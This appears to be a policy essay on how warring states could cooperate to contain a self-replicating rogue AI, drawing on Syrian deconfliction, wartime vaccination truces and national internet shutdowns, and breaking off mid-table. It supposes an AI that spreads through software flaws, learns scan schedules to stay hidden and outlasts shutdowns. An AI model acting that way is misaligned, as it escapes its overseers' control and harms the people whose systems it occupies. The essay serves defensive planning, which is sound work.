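A and B could each delete copies on their own machines without any agreement. But if A reaches into B's networks, B could mistake the work for an attack, because B can't watch A's specialists as American drones watched the Taliban. Scanning means sending messages to many machines to see which answer and what software they run, and hackers do the same before a break-in. To disable an infected machine remotely, A may have to break into it, perhaps through the same flaw the AI used. B's logs would then show an intruder from an enemy country shutting down a server.

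A could make its work recognisable by declaring it over the incident channel beforehand:

| A declares | Example | How it helps B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 200 server addresses, each with its owner and city | B can object to any of them, and a mismatch between address and owner reveals a typing error |
| Times | 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. on a given date | B can treat anything outside those hours as hostile |
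| Methods | Stop one named program; copy nothing and leave nothing behind | B can compare its logs with the promise |
| Origin | Four addresses from which A will work | B can tell A's specialists from the AI |
| Off-limits systems | Nuclear command, missile warning, air defence, hospitals, power stations | B knows that an intrusion there is not part of the hunt |
| Order to stop | One word that any duty officer can give without a reason | B can halt a mistake in seconds |

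The off-limits systems are the hardest item. If B listed the addresses of its nuclear command network, it would give A a list of targets. B might also not know every commercial cable or server that the network depends on. A safer approach would be for B to name these systems only in general terms and let A touch only the machines B has approved. This is slower, because A has to ask again whenever it finds another copy of the AI.

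B would often prefer to disable the machines itself, and A should let it. A's specialists are more useful where B has no staff or doesn't know how to stop the AI. Even then, A should suspend programs instead of erasing disks, so that B can undo a mistake and keep the evidence.

A missile strike on a data center is far more dangerous, whether or not the laws of war allow it. B's radar crews would see missiles but not know where they were going or what they carried. Shayrat is the closest precedent. Russia held its fire after an hour or two of notice, but the missiles were aimed at its ally, not at Russia. If A had an hour to warn B about a data center, A would do better to ask B to cut the power.

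### Why dividing the map works badly on networks

Even in Syria, separation by area worked better in the air than on the ground. Hamilton points out that both countries had good radar coverage and that only a few air forces were involved. On the ground, nobody knew where all the forces were, and some of the smaller groups kept changing sides. Computer networks are more like the ground, because B sees the last computer an intruder came through but not who sent it.

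Distance hardly matters on a network either. In 2013, researchers at the University of Michigan showed that a single computer could scan almost every public IPv4 address in about 45 minutes. B has no buffer zone that would give it time to ask what an intruder wants. National borders also don't separate the two sides' machines. If A disables a server in C that both sides use, B loses a service that had nothing to do with the AI.

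A dividing line could also protect the AI. Hamilton writes that Russia and the Syrian government often made deals to let Islamic State fighters leave an area rather than fight them. Some then crossed to the American side, where U.S. forces and the SDF had to fight them. If B only drove the AI's copies off its own servers, they could move to A's, and if they later moved back, A's specialists could not follow them across the line.

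Separating operations by time is more promising. If B knows that A will scan between two and four in the morning, B can hold back its automatic defences against A's four addresses during that time. The AI might learn the timetable and stay inactive during scans, so A and B should vary the hours and agree on them over a channel the AI cannot read. If the copies multiply by the hour, nightly scans are too infrequent, and B's own staff have to do most of the scanning.

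### Cover for ordinary attacks

B's generals would object that A could use a declared hunt for the AI as cover for an ordinary attack, and events in Syria support that objection. In September 2017 the Russians repeatedly announced strikes on Islamic State at places where SDF fighters were advancing. The Americans told the Russians that the fighters were there, but most of the strikes went ahead anyway, and one wounded ten fighters. The attack near Khasham started from a strip of land east of the Euphrates that the Americans had let Russian and Syrian forces keep.

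The United States also benefited from routine calls when it bombed Syrian government sites in April 2018. Dunford said the United States had cleared the airspace with the Russians in the usual way but had not coordinated targets. He added that the Russians "may not have found anything unusual" in the call, according to a news report that brabari800 reposted as *The United States used its de-confliction phone line with Russia*.

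Approving another state's operation also carries a political risk. In September 2016, when Washington was considering joint operations with Russia, Senator John McCain warned that the American military would "effectively own" Russian air strikes in the eyes of the world (Military Times, *Joint Chiefs chairman Russia responsible for attack on aid convoy*, 2016). If B approved A's hunt and it disabled a hospital's computers, B's leaders would share the blame.

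But A is already attacking B, so B should count only the extra harm that its permission makes possible. Let $G$ be B's gain if A keeps its word, $X$ the extra damage A could do by abusing the permission, and $p$ the probability that it will. If an abused permission brings B no gain, B should agree when $(1-p)G > pX$, or

$$p < \frac{G}{G+X}$$

Suppose the gain is 10. For ordinary web servers that A could attack anyway, the extra damage might be 5, and B should agree unless it thinks the chance of abuse is above 67%. For servers connected to air defence, the extra damage might be 90, and the limit falls to 10%. B can therefore reasonably approve one list of servers and refuse another on the same day.

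An attacker that declares its attack also loses surprise. Justin Bronk writes in RUSI's *US and Russia clash over Trump’s strike on Syria* (2017) that the warning to Russia before the Shayrat strike would have reached the Syrian air force immediately and let it move its working jets. An army that wanted to cripple B's servers would usually do better not to announce the attack.

Spying is harder to rule out, because A's specialists could stop the AI as promised and leave a hidden way back in. B should record everything they do, disconnect each machine when they finish, and reinstall its software from a clean copy before using it again.

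## Working across the front line: vaccination truces and disease surveillance in war

A's specialists can't remotely disable a copy of the AI on a machine that B has already disconnected, so somebody has to go into the building. B's own engineers may not know this AI, so B might need people from A or from a neutral state to cross the front and work in a data center that B's army also uses. The closest precedents are medical truces, in which several armies have stopped fighting for a few hours or months so that health workers could reach people on both sides.

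### Truces in El Salvador, Sudan and Gaza

By 1984, El Salvador's government had been fighting the guerrillas of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front for four years, and preventable diseases were killing many children in the war zones. That July, James Grant, the head of UNICEF, suggested to President José Napoleón Duarte that the war could stop while children were vaccinated. The archbishop of San Salvador secured a promise from the guerrillas to hold their fire. *Facilitating safe access to immunizations for children in El Salvador*, by Aust and Goens, collects documents from the time and later recollections. At first, each side suspected that a truce would help the other. Organisers explained the whole programme to guerrilla representatives, who passed it on to their field commanders for a decision. This process took months.

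The fighting stopped on three Sundays in 1985. Health workers vaccinated 217,000 children on 3 February, 265,000 on 3 March and 241,000 on 21 April. Aust and Goens give a total of 720,000 children, but this seems to be the sum of the three days, and many children came more than once. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) put the target at 400,000 children and described the truce as undeclared. Not having to declare it probably made the truce easier for two sides that did not recognise each other.

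Duarte launched the campaign on television and could take credit for a day of peace. The guerrillas got vaccines for families in the areas they held, and some of their own members gave the injections. The press reported no disruption at any vaccination post on the first two Sundays. The two sides repeated the truces every year for six years, until the war ended, according to UNICEF USA's *Negotiating Ceasefires to Save Children’s Lives*.

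Sudan's truce was much longer. Former US president Jimmy Carter negotiated it between the government and the southern rebels, mainly to fight guinea worm, a parasite people catch from drinking water. The government announced a two-month ceasefire on 27 March 1995, and both sides later extended it. *Implementation of Health Initiatives During a Cease-Fire* (1995), by the US public health agency CDC, reports that work sped up only in late April, halfway through the first truce. On 27 April, health officials from both sides met in Juba and exchanged maps of infected villages. By 13 June, health workers had visited 2,028 villages and found guinea worm in at least 651 where nobody had recorded it before. They had also vaccinated about 36,000 children against measles and 31,000 against polio.

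Civilians on both sides benefited, and both armies could rest and resupply. Each side accused the other of breaking the ceasefire, but it lasted about six months, according to the Carter Center's *Historic Cease-fire Gave Guinea Worm Program the Break It Needed*. The war then resumed and continued for almost another decade.

The pauses in fighting for polio vaccination in Gaza are the best-documented recent case. Laboratories confirmed the virus in Gaza's sewage on 16 July 2024. On 16 August the health ministry confirmed that polio had paralysed a ten-month-old child, and WHO and UNICEF asked for a pause. No record of the negotiations has been published, but *Polio vaccination campaigns in conflicts* (Sabahelzain, Agha and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs them. WHO's local office negotiated with the Israeli military body that controls access to Gaza, UN officials and other intermediaries negotiated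 with Hamas, and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken pressed Israel directly. Israel and Hamas accepted daily pauses from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m., first in central Gaza, then in the south, then in the north. Vaccination began on 1 September.

Israel had refused a general ceasefire until Hamas released the hostages, but it could agree to the pauses without giving up that position. It also had an interest in stopping the virus, since at least 175,000 Israeli children were unvaccinated and its soldiers were going home from Gaza. Hamas gained protection for Gaza's children and some hours of quiet without releasing anyone.

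By 13 September health workers had vaccinated 552,451 children, according to *Public health round-up* (2024). On 9 September, during the first round, Israeli troops stopped a UN convoy carrying campaign staff and held it for about eight hours, saying they wanted to question Palestinian suspects in it.

The second round went worse. Organisers postponed its northern phase on 23 October because bombing was heavy and no pause was assured. When they resumed on 2 November, the pause covered only Gaza City. That day a strike on a clinic there injured six people, four of them children, according to the BBC's *Gaza polio vaccinations to resume after WHO reports strike on clinic*. A Gaza official blamed an Israeli drone, and Israel said it did not believe it was responsible. UNICEF's *Second round of polio campaign in Gaza completed amid ongoing conflict* (2024) reports that 556,774 children were vaccinated,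 94% of the target, and estimates that 7,000 to 10,000 in the far north got no second dose.

The 94% is probably too high. The same count puts coverage in central Gaza at 103%, so the population estimates were wrong. *Humanitarian access improves quality of polio vaccination campaign in the Gaza Strip* (2025), from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), reports that vaccinators reached nearly 603,000 children in February 2025, during a full ceasefire. If that many children had been there in November, the second round reached at most 92%. WHO's *Mass polio vaccination campaign to continue in the Gaza Strip* (2025) reports that sewage from two places still contained the virus in December and January, though nobody else had fallen ill with polio.

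Vaccination can succeed without reaching everyone. UNICEF gives 90% coverage in every community as the minimum for stopping this strain, because the virus then reaches too few unprotected children to keep spreading. An AI can search the whole internet for the few machines that nobody has repaired, so A and B could not rely on a similar threshold.

### Why polio gets a pause and water does not

Broken pipes and sewers in Gaza also spread disease to Israel, yet attempts to arrange a truce for repairing them stalled. Sabahelzain and colleagues compare these attempts with the polio vaccination truce. A polio campaign needs only a few days and leaves both armies where they were. Anyone can count the vaccinated children, who plainly aren't fighters. Polio also has an international programme with decades of experience and billions of dollars behind it. Clean water needs lasting repairs, adult fighters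 drink it too, and whoever controls the pipes can put pressure on the enemy.

A data center is more like a water pipe than a vaccine, because armies use it, it supports the enemy's economy, and the side that shuts it down gains an advantage. B's generals would therefore object less to a visit that only removes the AI than to one that also repairs damaged servers, and they would worry that A's specialists might leave the servers in worse condition. A and B could agree on removal alone and leave repairs to the building's owner.

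### Disease surveillance on both sides of a front

Syria's warring sides watched for epidemics for more than a decade, mostly without crossing the front. In September 2012, WHO and the Syrian health ministry set up the warning system EWARS, which covered only government-held areas, according to *Measles in conflict-affected northern Syria*. The Assistance Coordination Unit, a Turkey-based relief body linked to the opposition, started a second system, EWARN, in 2013. Clinics in each system reported weekly counts of certain diseases and symptoms, and an unusual rise set off an alert.

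A polio outbreak tested this arrangement in its first year. To detect polio, doctors report every child who suddenly develops limp, paralysed limbs. Other illnesses also cause such paralysis everywhere, so doctors who find fewer than two non-polio cases a year per 100,000 children under 15 are probably missing polio cases too. Syria's rate in 2012 was 1.4, according to *Response to a Large Polio Outbreak in a Setting of Conflict*. The outbreak came to light in October 2013 in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, much of which the government no longer controlled.

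It isn't clear which side's system first detected the polio outbreak. *Response to a Large Polio Outbreak in a Setting of Conflict* credits an early warning network that it says was WHO's, but it calls the network EWARN, the name of the opposition's system. *Measles in conflict-affected northern Syria* instead says that the opposition's system was created because of the outbreak. Afterwards each side vaccinated the children it could reach. The health ministry worked from Damascus with WHO and UNICEF, while opposition groups sent volunteers through the north with vaccine brought in from Turkey. Syria had 36 cases of this strain in 2013 and 2014. By 2014 the rate of non-polio paralysis cases had risen to 4.0, so doctors were finding far more of the paralysed children.

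Reporting was surprisingly good for a country at war. At the end of 2014, 321 of the opposition system's 335 clinics were sending reports, according to *The role of public health information in assistance to populations*. But the opposition's and government's systems had little contact, and their numbers didn't match. Alhaffar, Abbara and colleagues (2025) found in *The early warning and response systems in Syria* that the opposition's system recorded about 10.2 million cases a year on average and the government's only 1.1 million, although by 2024 the government's system covered far more people. Double counting and worse health in the north may each explain part of the gap. Alhaffar and colleagues also tested several alert rules on data from four northern districts. The best rule for measles caught 81% of outbreaks and gave two weeks' warning before the peak, but the best for jaundice caught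 only 29%.

A and B could each search their own networks using the same written method, without letting the other in. They would first have to agree on what counts as a copy of the AI. If A counts infected machines and B counts every running instance, B might report nine times as many copies as A and suspect that A was hiding the rest. Weekly reports would also be far too slow for an AI whose copies might double every day.

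Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority cooperated more closely. Two American organisations, Search for Common Ground and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, brought their health officials and academics together in November 2002, according to *Enhanced Surveillance for Detection and Management of Infectious Diseases*. The group became the Middle East Consortium on Infectious Disease Surveillance (MECIDS). Its members began by sharing data on salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning and an uncontroversial subject, and later moved on to influenza. *Review of Israel’s action and response during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how they exchanged data and laboratory methods during the pandemic.

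There seems to be no public record of MECIDS members exchanging data since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, though private contacts may have survived. *Public health, war and cross-border challenges* (Grotto, Agha and colleagues, 2025) describes regional collaboration as limited despite the danger of polio crossing borders. The paper has both Israeli and Palestinian authors, so some professional ties remain.

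An older Israeli-Palestinian arrangement better shows what surveillance can miss. After a polio outbreak in 1988, an Israeli government laboratory began testing sewage from Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. In 2013, these tests revealed polio spreading in southern Israel before anyone had fallen ill, and Israeli and Palestinian authorities coordinated their vaccination campaigns. In 2024, sewage tests again detected the virus first, a month before doctors confirmed that the paralysed child had polio. But judging by its mutations, the virus may have reached Gaza as early as September 2023 and gone unnoticed for nine months.

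### The CIA's vaccination ruse

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a vaccination campaign in the town and collect DNA from the children in the compound. *CIA Ran Fake Vaccine Program to Target Osama Bin Laden* (Schone, 2011) reports that Afridi got into the compound but obtained no DNA from the family. American troops killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* exposed the ruse in July.

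The Pakistani Taliban then accused vaccinators of spying for the CIA and claimed that polio vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims. *In vaccines we trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured the effect by comparing children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of support relative to those at the 10th. The decline was larger for girls, which fits the sterilisation rumour. Vaccination teams were equally active in both kinds of district, so parents had probably changed their minds. Areas with more Islamist support also had more polio afterwards.

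The comparison can't separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda that exploited it. It also leaves out any loss of trust that was equal across all areas, so the total damage could have been greater.

From mid-2012, local militants banned polio vaccination in parts of Pakistan's tribal areas, and about 350,000 children missed their doses, according to *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (2013). The ban lasted more than two years, according to *Eradicating polio in Pakistan*. The CIA's ruse was only one cause, as the militants were also demanding an end to American drone strikes. In *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, Badizadegan and Thompson (2025) counted 359 deaths in attacks on polio vaccination worldwide between 1998 and 2024. They found that attacks in Pakistan rose substantially after the CIA's operation, but they also mention other causes, including militancy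 and misinformation. The attacks continue. On 3 November 2026, gunmen killed two police officers assigned to protect vaccinators in northwestern Pakistan, a day after suspected militants abducted four polio workers in another district, according to ABC News' *Suspected militants kill 2 police officers guarding polio workers in Pakistan* (2026).

In August 2013 the CIA's director banned any operational use of vaccination programmes or their staff, including collecting DNA through them, but the public learned of the ban only in May 2014. In the CIA's *[AIN] RE* (2014), an email exchange with a reporter that the agency later released, a spokesperson points out that militants had been attacking aid workers in Pakistan for years before the bin Laden raid. This is a fair objection to blaming the ruse for all the violence. But the militants' claim that vaccinators were spies had been true at least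 once, and it would be hard to persuade frightened parents that it was no longer true.

### Sending technicians into an enemy data center

The medical arrangements lasted when the task was narrow, both sides accepted the staff, the pause in fighting had an end date, each side could see a benefit, and nobody used the visits to spy. The CIA broke the last condition. A and B would find some of these conditions much harder to meet in a data center.

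A soldier can see what a vaccinator is doing, but may not be able to tell whether a visiting technician is stopping a copy of the AI or stealing a military file, since both look like typing. B could reduce the risk by letting the visitors read the screen and give advice while its own engineer typed. It could also confine them to one hall and keep any equipment they brought. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a state cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before international inspectors come in. But some of the AI's copies may be running on the machines that B wants to cover, and B's own staff would have to search those.

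Vaccinators were usually local people. Guerrillas gave injections in El Salvador and Palestinian health workers did most of the work in Gaza, so none of the three truces depended on one army's specialists working in enemy territory. The nearest equivalent to these vaccinators would be engineers from neutral State C, especially if they had serviced the same kinds of machines in A and B before the war. Both states should approve a list of names in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject an inspector when the name goes on the list, but not once an inspection has been announced. Without a similar rule, B could stop the team on the road, as Israeli troops did with the UN convoy.

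A pause could be as short as Gaza's nine hours and cover much less ground, perhaps one building, its power supply and the road to it. B might use those hours to move military work into the building that A had promised not to bomb, so the promise should end on time even if the containment work isn't finished. The two sides could then agree to another day's pause, much as those in Sudan extended their ceasefire.

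The benefit to each side is easier to see with a rogue AI than with polio, because the AI could be damaging both armies' computers. Israel was protecting itself from only a possible outbreak, and it probably still needed American pressure to agree.

Either side would also have a reason to steal the AI, which it could use as a weapon, whereas neither army in Gaza had any use for a sample of the poliovirus. A technician could carry the AI's weights out in a bag, so the team and its hosts should search each other's equipment and destroy the infected disks with both present. B could still hide a copy before the team arrived.

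Promises not to spy are weak, so it matters when A would gain from breaking one. Let $I$ be the value to A of the secrets a technician could steal, $c$ the chance that B catches the theft, and $W$ the value to A of the remaining containment work, which B would stop if it caught A. Spying pays if

$$I > cW$$

The CIA had little stake in vaccinating Abbottabad's children, so its $W$ was close to zero, and Pakistani families suffered most of the harm from exposure. A has much more to lose while copies of the AI in B are still attacking it. As an invented example, suppose the secrets are worth 10 and the chance of being caught is 30%. At the start, when $W$ is 100, spying carries an expected loss of 30, so A should refrain. Near the end, when $W$ has fallen to 20, the expected loss is only 6, so A gains by spying. B should therefore admit outside specialists early to identify the AI and train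 B's staff, then finish the job without them.

The other difficulty is that truces take time to arrange. El Salvador's first truce came about seven months after Grant proposed it. Gaza's vaccinations began 16 days after doctors confirmed the paralysed child's case, which was fast for wartime diplomacy but would be far too slow for an AI that spreads within days or hours. Even with an approved list and a signed agreement, a team might need a day to reach B through a neutral country. During the first hours, B's engineers would have to rely on advice by telephone or radio. Visiting teams are better suited to the slower work after B has cut off the infected machines, when the copies on them can no longer spread.

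## Cutting networks and data centers: what national shutdowns can and cannot do

B's engineers can isolate one infected machine by unplugging it. If they can't find the infected machines, the government may have to cut off a data center, a region or the whole country. Several governments have disconnected their countries, mostly to stop protesters from organising. Their shutdowns show how quickly a country can disconnect, what this costs and what keeps working, although none of these governments was trying to contain an AI.

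### How a government disconnects a country

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which addresses they can reach through it. These announcements are called routes. If a country's operators withdraw their routes, foreign networks can no longer direct traffic to that country. An engineer can do this from a keyboard in minutes, and anyone who monitors routes will see it. But withdrawing routes mainly stops incoming traffic. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues found in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* that some Egyptian networks could probably still send data abroad in 2011 after their routes had gone.

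A government can instead block traffic at the gateways, where the country's networks connect to foreign ones. Routers there discard the data while the routes stay in place, and the government can let approved traffic through. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) describes how Iran's gateway company can cut off the whole country this way without any action by individual operators. A country without a central gateway has to order each operator to disconnect, which takes longer if there are hundreds of them.

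Some governments cut only mobile service. Iran did this at night for about two weeks in 2022, for around 100 hours in total, and left fixed lines working to limit the economic damage, according to *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) by IODA, an internet-measurement project at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Data centers use fixed lines, so a mobile shutdown would do little against an AI running in them.

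Cutting electricity is the crudest of these methods and the only one that stops computers as well as connections. In September 2026 an Iranian deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink's satellite internet service spread widely, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the power instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) interprets this as an unusually direct admission that Iran's shutdowns depend on equipment the state physically controls.

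### Egypt and Iran

The table compares five shutdowns. The figures for Egypt come from Dainotti and colleagues. The figures for Iran come from IODA, from Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, and from *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026).

| Shutdown | Speed | Share lost | What stayed connected | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | Most routes within 20 minutes | 94% of routes | One operator, for four more days | 5 days |
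| Iran, November 2019 | Varied widely between operators | 36% of routes, but nearly all access | Domestic network | About 5 days |
| Iran, June 2025 | About a day | About 90% of international traffic | Domestic network and some approved foreign services | 4 days to 2 weeks |
| Iran, January 2026 | Just over 2 hours | About 97% of responses to test signals | Very little at first, even inside Iran | 10 to 20 days |
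| Iran, February to May 2026 | About a day | About 99% of visible computers | Domestic network and parts of the state's own networks | Nearly 3 months |

The lengths are uncertain because access returned in stages and researchers disagree about when a shutdown ended. The shares can't be compared exactly because they measure different things. In the first days of Iran's 2026 wartime shutdown, one monitoring group put connectivity at 4% of normal and another at 1%, while Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, saw traffic at less than 0.1% of its earlier peak.

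Egypt could act fast because few people had to cooperate. The land links from all its undersea cables ended in one building, the Ramses Exchange, which the state telephone company controlled. The one operator that initially stayed online, which served the stock exchange and several banks, went offline on 31 January. Reconnecting was just as quick, with more than 2,500 routes coming back in under half an hour on 2 February.

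The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that the shutdown cost Egypt $90 million, or $18 million a day, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The estimate is a minimum because, according to CIPESA's *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services*, it covers only the revenue telephone and internet companies lost and leaves out damage to tourism, online shopping and call centres.

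Iran has changed how it shuts down the internet since 2019, when many of its routes disappeared. In the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns, the gateway company discarded traffic but left 80% to 88% of Iran's routes in place. Someone watching only the routes would have thought the country was still connected.

Iran's internet shutdown in June 2025 is the closest precedent for isolating a country to protect it from hostile software. Iran was at war with Israel and said it wanted to deter Israeli cyberattacks. It kept running its National Information Network, which connects Iranian users to Iranian services when foreign links are down, and began restoring approved foreign access within a day. But Iran's attackers were mostly abroad, while a country trying to contain an AI would also face attacks from its own servers.

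In January 2026, during mass protests, Iran's government shut down the domestic network as well as the international gateway. Even landline calls became unreliable. Project Ainita, a group that studies Iran's internet, thought the shutdown looked rushed. When the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the government again closed the gateway but kept the domestic network running. In April it started selling selected businesses and officials a less restricted service called Internet Pro.

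IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) cites an estimate by the fact-checking site FactNameh that the wartime shutdown cost Iran around $40 million a day. At that rate, the total would be about $3.5 billion. The war also damaged Iran's economy, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the shutdown.

Even at the lowest point, about 10,000 Iranian computers were still visible from abroad. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that many belonged to mobile operators, hosting companies and the state's main network. Others only appeared to be in Iran, or connected through foreign companies, so the gateway had never controlled them. The remaining 1% matters little to a government that wants to silence protesters, but one that wants to contain an AI would have to know what those computers were, especially the ones at hosting companies, which rent out compute.

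Counting computers from abroad can also mislead. After both shutdowns in 2026, scans seemed to find about 3.6 times as many computers in Iran as before. Most of the extra ones didn't exist. A device at the gateway was sending replies from about three million addresses, including some that no computer can use.

### Russia's isolation law and tests

Russia has prepared for isolation more openly than any other large country. A 2019 law requires internet operators to install state-controlled filtering equipment and lets the regulator, Roskomnadzor, take over traffic routing in an emergency. The government has held several tests since. In summer 2021 the Russian news outlet RBC reported that one had included physically disconnecting the Russian internet from the rest of the world. In December 2024 people in Dagestan and neighbouring regions lost access to many foreign services for about a day.

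These tests are weaker evidence than the Iranian shutdowns because Russia has published no measurements of how much traffic stopped in 2021 or for how long, and the 2024 test affected only a few regions. Russia also has far more operators and foreign links than Egypt had, so nobody outside the government can say whether it could disconnect completely within hours.

The equipment has made smaller disruptions easier. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) uses three sets of measurements to document a sharp rise in disruptions and blocking since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and argues that the state's shift to centralised traffic control made this possible. Russians have gone back to cash and paper maps (The Irish Times, *‘Nothing works’*, 2026), and state companies to landlines (Euronews, *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines*, 2026). A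 government planning to isolate its networks could install landlines in hospitals, power stations and data centers beforehand.

Concentrating internet infrastructure at home would make it easier for a state to shut down its data centers, but it also makes them easier for an enemy to find. Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia’s “Sovereign Internet” Campaign* (2026) argues that Russia made its internet more vulnerable by concentrating the infrastructure on its own territory, within reach of Ukrainian drones.

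### Three last resorts

A national shutdown relies on a government's authority over its own operators. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examined what one government could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world and threatened the survival of humanity or of the US government. It considered three measures and found serious problems with all of them.

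One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that an electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centers may have similar protection. Power grids are more exposed, but people would need electricity to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and respond in kind, and this danger would be even greater between A and B because they are already at war.

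Another is to shut down the global internet. Vermeer looked at three ways to do this:

- The largest network companies could all withdraw their routes. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once.
- The United States could disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States. Copies of the records would keep most of the system working for about a day, and Vermeer doubts that a capable AI would depend on it.
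- Workers could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, as well as many private links, so the job would take thousands of people and would still leave gaps.

Any of these measures would badly disrupt payments, public safety and industry without removing a single copy of the AI, and the people hunting for copies would have to work without the internet. The remaining measure is to use specialised AI to hunt the rogue AI or use up the compute it needs. This is speculative, and people might lose control of the specialised AI too.

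Vermeer considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The study excludes cutting power to data centers and isolating parts of networks because their effects are local. But A, B and C could each do both on their own territory, and together they might cover most of the places where copies of the AI run. The study is therefore a good argument against relying on one country to stop a rogue AI everywhere. It supports joint action only indirectly, because Vermeer recommends planning with other countries but doesn't assess how well coordinated national shutdowns would work.

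### Copies already inside

Isolating a country does not stop the copies of the AI already running there. Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown illustrates this on a small scale. Many Egyptian computers were infected with malware, and some belonged to a botnet, a group of infected machines that one operator controls remotely. On 31 January, while Egypt was offline, the botnet began scanning the internet for a particular service. The Egyptian machines seem not to have received the command because they couldn't reach their controller. Two days later, soon after Egypt reconnected, they began scanning too. Dainotti and colleagues saw the traffic from Egypt rise well above its level before the shutdown.

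The botnet's machines needed instructions from abroad, so isolation paused this part of their activity. A copy of the AI needs no instructions and may be able to spread to other machines in the country if the domestic network stays up, as it did in most of Iran's shutdowns. If 400 copies are inside A when it disconnects and their number doubles every day, A would have 12,800 after five days, the length of Egypt's shutdown.

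To contain an AI, a government would therefore have to divide its domestic network too, down to single data centers if necessary. Iran came closest to this in January 2026, when it shut down its domestic network, but the shutdown also made it harder for people to communicate. Engineers removing an AI would still need a way to share what they found.

### Shutting down data centers

Shutting down a data center stops every copy of the AI running in it, which cutting its network connections doesn't do. The AI may start again when the power returns unless engineers clean the disks first.

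A data center's operator can usually shut it down fastest, and can do so in an orderly way that spares particular machines. It is less clear who can force an unwilling operator to act. In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" during a war or threat of war, but no court seems to have decided whether that includes an AI data center. China's Cybersecurity Law lets authorities, with central government approval, restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security emergency, but this power covers connections, not computing. In neutral C, operators may also have contracts that promise uninterrupted service to customers in A and B.

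If a government cuts off a data center's electricity to get around the operator, batteries and diesel generators will typically keep it running for a day or more. If the AI doubles its numbers daily, C would do better to spend that day persuading the operator.

AI compute is concentrated in a few countries. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%, although its data covered only 10% to 20% of the total. Compute is also concentrated within countries. Vermeer cites an estimate that between 50% and 70% of internet traffic passed through data centers in one Virginia county in 2016. A few governments could therefore switch off most of the large facilities, but switching off every small one would be much harder, and a single copy of the AI needs only a few chips.

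The damage from closing a data center depends on what else runs there. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, took 709 systems offline. The fire destroyed only about 100 of them, and staff switched off most of the rest as a precaution. Postal banking and digital identity cards stopped working. Two weeks later, officials had restored less than a third of the systems. A planned shutdown should be easier to reverse, but operators rarely practice switching off a whole building, and they may discover only afterwards which systems depend on each other.

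Shutting down data centers may affect people in other countries. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centers in Virginia disrupted British banks and Britain's tax authority. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine moved government records and its largest bank's systems to foreign data centers to protect them from missiles. If State B had moved similar systems to State C, a shutdown in C could stop salaries and pensions in B. C would have to ask A and B which services they depended on, and each would hesitate to answer if the list might reach its enemy.

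A government could spare many of these services by switching off only the specialised AI chips, since most payment systems and medical records run on ordinary processors. It would need an up-to-date register of where the chips were. It would also lose any hospital or power-grid software that relied on AI, and a state at war might lose its air defences too. The Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that promotes internet access, says shutdowns can put people's health and safety at risk by cutting off communication. This is a good reason to plan exceptions for services that have to stay on, though engineers would have to check the machines each exception left running.

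### How much time a shutdown buys

Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies, their number doubles every day, and a shutdown removes 90% of them at once. The remaining 100 become 200 after one day, 400 after two and 800 after three, and they reach 1,000 again after about 3.3 days. If $d$ is the time the copies take to double and $f$ is the share removed, their number recovers after

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{1}{1-f}$$

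If a rogue AI's copies double every day, removing 99% of them delays its spread by about 6.6 days, and removing 99.9% delays it by about 10. Each tenfold cut in surviving copies adds 3.3 days, but finding the last few copies is probably much harder than finding the first few hundred. If the copies double every hour, removing 99% delays the spread by only 6.6 hours.

The formula assumes that the governments remove copies only once, that the survivors multiply as fast as before, and that they never run out of machines. All three assumptions favour the AI. If the governments instead removed 90% of the copies every day, 1,000 copies would fall to fewer than two in four days, even if the survivors doubled daily. At that growth rate, the governments would have to remove more than half the copies each day to reduce their number.

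The calculation also assumes that governments can reach copies everywhere. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 copies are in A, 400 in B and 200 in C:

| Action | Copies left | Time until there are 1,000 again |
|---|---|---|
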